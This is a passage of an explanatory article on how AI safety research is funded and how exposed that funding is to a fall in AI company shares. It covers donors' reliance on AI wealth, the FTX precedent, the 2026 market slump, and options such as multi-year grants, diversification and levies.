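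| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |

Manifund's estimates total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, including a little double counting. Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54%, but much of the new money is closely tied to AI. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's value, and Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic.

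Government money doesn't depend directly on AI revenue or share prices, but the research grants are fairly small. AI Forge, a programme run by two American science agencies, offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has just over £27 million, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so some of that money comes from the AI industry. Government institutes also pay for their own staff and testing, and Berger told Smith that the institutes have had trouble keeping people.

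Laws can also force companies to spend money on safety. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026. The requirement still applies if a developer's share price falls, but ends if the developer closes. If ten companies each paid $5 million for an audit, the total would be $50 million a year, less than 3% of what philanthropists expect to give in 2026. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but audit fees don't pay for research into unsolved safety problems.

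### What a fall in AI shares does to a donor

Suppose one funder has 60% of its assets in AI shares and another has 10%. If AI shares fall by half and nothing else changes, the first funder loses 30% of its assets and the second loses 5%. But AI companies now make up so much of the stock market that other investments would probably fall too.

| | 60% in AI shares | 10% in AI shares |
|---|---|---|
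| AI shares halve, other assets unchanged | $7.0bn (−30%) | $9.5bn (−5%) |
| AI shares halve, other assets fall by a fifth | $6.2bn (−38%) | $7.7bn (−23%) |
| AI shares double, other assets unchanged | $16.0bn (+60%) | $11.0bn (+10%) |

The effect on new applicants can be much larger. If the first funder gives away 10% of its assets each year, its budget falls from $1 billion to $700 million in the first case. If it has already promised $600 million to existing grantees, the amount left for new applicants falls from $400 million to $100 million, or by 75%.

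If a funder believes that the next few years matter most, it can keep spending $1 billion a year after its assets fall and run out of money sooner. In practice, though, asset values do influence grants. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, reported that Coefficient had renewed its support partly because Coefficient's main funder, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, had more assets available.

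Reliable figures for donors' exposure are scarce. In a hostile social media post, Bass (2026) claimed that Good Ventures held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, and that this was most of its portfolio. That would make it similar to the first funder in the example, but the claim is unverified. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally. If the non-profit still owns the shares, a fall in their price could still reduce grants.

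### Todd's argument and the collapse of FTX

In 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that people working on AI safety should prepare for a crash in AI shares. He used the prices of options on Nvidia's shares to estimate about a 15% chance that the shares would lose more than half their value within a year. He thought this could happen even while AI kept improving, for example if revenue merely failed to double.

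Todd expected a crash to harm safety work in three ways. Donors would lose money, perhaps half their capital, because their other investments would fall too. People who had warned about powerful AI would look like alarmists, and politicians would lose interest in regulating it for some years. Cancelled projects and hostile press coverage would damage morale and cause quarrels within the field. But he also thought a 50% fall in AI shares might lengthen his AI timelines by a couple of years, which would leave more time to reduce the risks.

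He compared this with the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of the main donors to effective altruism, a movement that directs money to the causes where it expects to do the most good, including AI safety. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had made about $160 million in grants and investments in its first year. Its staff resigned within days of the collapse, and some people never received money they had been promised. Others worried that they might have to return money they had already spent, because a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes reclaim its gifts. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's projects, agreed to return about $27 million.

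Moskovitz's fortune, the other main source of money, shrank in the same year. Much of it came from Meta, which lost almost two thirds of its stock-market value during 2022.

Todd thought, with good reason, that the shortage after an AI crash would probably be milder than the one in 2023. A donor whose shares lose half their value still has the other half, and nobody can reclaim past grants because the market fell. But safety funders depend on AI wealth more than they did in 2024, when the OpenAI Foundation was not yet a funder and Anthropic's staff could not sell shares on a stock exchange.

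A fall in share prices alone would probably cause a delay of a few months at most, so safety researchers would gain less time than Todd expected. They could use that time only if they still had funding.

Others in the field worry more about credibility than money. If investors decided that developers had oversold their models, the public might dismiss warnings about superhuman AI as part of the sales pitch. Some of these writers also think poor returns would ease the race and slow the arrival of new models, so researchers could study existing ones or use them as assistants in the meantime.

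A crash could also make safety research cheaper. If a group spends half its budget on salaries and half on computing, and the rent for chips halves, it can do the same work for 75% of the money. A 30% cut in its grant would then leave it short by only 5% of its original budget. Unemployed engineers would push salaries down too. Coefficient has named larger computing budgets and higher salaries as reasons its grants are growing.

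### Safety funders in the autumn of 2026

The fall in share prices in late 2026 is a first, rather weak test of whether poor returns reduce safety funding. No large safety funder appears to have announced cuts by early December. The Nasdaq was then about 12% below its October record. If a funder held 60% of its assets in shares and they fell by the same amount, it would have lost about 7% of its wealth. Coefficient's AI safety commitments had roughly tripled in a year.

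Anthropic's shares, which matter most to future safety funding, rose in value. Pollard reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May and that it went public at $1.5 trillion during the slump. Its shares fell back almost to the $83 offer price on 20 November but closed at $88.91. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company plans to put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. Its roughly 5,300 employees hold another $232 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026).

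The founders' pledge would still be worth $56 billion after a 50% fall in value, about 30 times what Manifund expects all safety funders to give in 2026. But a pledge has no fixed schedule, and much of the money will probably go to causes such as global health. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so a crash before then would reduce their donations.

Safety organisations are already hiring in expectation of this money. Coefficient is encouraging its grantees to expand, partly because it expects new donors and thinks organisations need time to prepare for them. Kairos, which helps people start careers in AI safety, doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, grew from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year. If the new donations never came, these groups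 would have to cut back after expanding their payrolls well beyond 2025 levels.

Politicians have not lost interest either. After the worst day of the sell-off, Hashim still expected Congress to pass a strict AI safety law in early 2027. But investors had not given up on AI, and Todd was thinking of a much larger fall.

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people in the field how likely OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One cited an estimate of 10% from Claude and said they would have guessed higher. Another wondered whether the loss would matter much, since money might be worth less to safety work if that happened. That depends on the cause. After a price war between developers, their models would still be widely used, and safety work could still need the money.

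### Whether profits help or harm safety research

Some argue that commercial success helps safety research because researchers can't study the most capable models unless somebody pays to build them. A profitable developer can give its safety staff early access to models and more computing power than any university could afford. Others argue that pressure to earn a return leads managers to move people and chips from safety work to whatever customers will pay for soonest.

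What happened to OpenAI's superalignment team is evidence for the second claim. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team less than a year later, while its sales were growing fast. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had also gone through a bitter fight over who should run it shortly after making the promise, so commercial pressure may not have been the only cause.

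Leike moved to Anthropic, another company that sells AI, and continued similar research there. His case fits both claims, since commercial money paid for his work at each company but protected it at only one.

A developer's safety budget is its total spending multiplied by the share that goes to safety, so the budget can grow even as the share falls. If spending rises from $20 billion to $50 billion while the share falls from 2% to 1%, the safety budget grows from $400 million to $500 million. Safety researchers then have more money, but they have to keep up with a company that is spending two and a half times as much as before.

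Poor returns could reduce both numbers. A company that is losing money has a reason to keep the safety work that customers notice, such as stopping an agent from deleting files, and to cut research that may not matter for years. OpenAI's heavy losses give it a stronger reason than most. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profit. That lets them defend spending on safety, but the company still has to earn or raise the money.

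### More automation with less money for safety

In the hardest case, AI keeps taking over work while its suppliers earn little. Suppose a developer does 20 billion tasks a year at $1 each, with running costs of 50 cents per task. It has $10 billion left for research of every kind, including safety. Competition then cuts the price to 55 cents, and customers buy 40 billion tasks. AI does twice as much work, but the developer has only $2 billion left for research.

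TNW argues that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for checking AI just as the case for checking it grew stronger. Donors who own those shares would lose money at the same time. The argument is right about a price war, when more people use AI and companies have less money to test it. But if shares crashed because AI didn't work well, customers would use it less, so the case for checking it would not grow stronger.

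Cheap open-weight models would make the problem worse. If many companies rent out the same model, each can leave safety testing to someone else, and the original developer can't withdraw the model once others have copied it. Support for displaced workers would also compete with safety research for public money while governments were collecting less income tax.

Employers and their customers would have most of the gains, so safety funding that relied on builders' profits or share prices would miss them.

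### Ways to protect the funding

Donors could sell AI shares and buy a wider range of assets. This would reduce their losses in a crash and make it harder to accuse them of profiting from the companies their grantees criticise. But they would have less money if AI grew very fast, which is when they expect to need it most. Holding AI shares to have more money in that situation is called mission hedging. Todd estimated that, if AI transformed the economy, a donor who held the whole stock market would give up more than 90% of the gains from owning only AI companies. However, mission hedging works badly in a price war, because AI can spread quickly while the shares fall.

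Coefficient has partly addressed the conflict of interest. By default, it and Good Ventures keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they now invest in, and donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. If those shares lost value, the loss would reduce funding for mosquito nets rather than funding for AI safety.

Multi-year grants give researchers time to adjust if funding falls. Coefficient's grant makers have recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Kairos has $50 million for two years. If the funder's assets fall, these grants protect the organisations that already have them but leave less for new applicants. They would run out during a slump as long as the one British electrical companies faced after 1882.

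Having several funders protects a research group less when their money comes from the same source. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the group's main supporters. But Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, so that fund and Coefficient now both depend partly on his fortune. Coefficient is trying to broaden its own donor base, and directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. But if the new donors made their money at Anthropic, a fall in the company's value would shrink all their fortunes at once.

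Public funding would be the most direct way to make AI safety work less dependent on the price of AI shares. Governments can borrow in a slump, when private donors are cutting back. But legislatures act slowly and can cancel a programme after an election. A publicly funded institute also can't keep specialists if AI companies offer them several times as much.

A levy on AI companies could provide steadier money if it applied to sales instead of profits. In the price-war example, the developer's revenue rises from $20 billion to $22 billion, so a 0.5% levy on sales would raise $100 million before the price war and $110 million after it. A levy on revenue minus running costs would raise 80% less after the price war than before. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers nearly all of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates.

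A sales levy would be hard to apply to AI that a company runs on its own chips, or to an AI feature inside a larger product. It would also fall on developers that were already losing money, and they would lobby against it. A levy on computing could cover companies that run their own models, but operators might move their data centres abroad to avoid it. A regulator funded by fees from an industry also has a reason to want that industry to grow.
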